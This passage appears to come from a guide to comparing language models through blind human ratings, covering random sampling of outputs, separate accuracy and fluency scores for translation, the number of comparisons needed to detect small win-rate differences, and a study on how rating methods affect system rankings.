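Human raters should then compare the models' outputs without knowing which model wrote which. The outputs should be chosen at random, because rating only suspicious ones would exaggerate any harm. For translation, raters need to see the source and score accuracy and fluency separately. For chat, a developer can also check whether the preference holds when the two answers are about the same length. Having the same people rate both models' outputs keeps differences in strictness from biasing the comparison, and having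 several people rate each output shows how much they disagree.

Smaller improvements take more comparisons to detect. If the better model wins 60% of the comparisons that aren't ties, about 195 such comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it wins 55%, about 780 are needed. When half the comparisons are ties, as in much of Wu and colleagues' study, reaching these numbers takes twice as many prompts.

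The rating method can matter as much as the number of ratings. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared three sets of human ratings for the same eight translation systems. The WMT ratings separated the systems into two statistically distinct groups, one containing seven systems. The researchers' own ratings with the same method produced six groups, and their new method produced seven. A result of "no difference" can therefore come from imprecise ratings, even when one model is better. The ranking also changed with the type of score, so a developer should decide in advance which errors matter most for the model's intended use.
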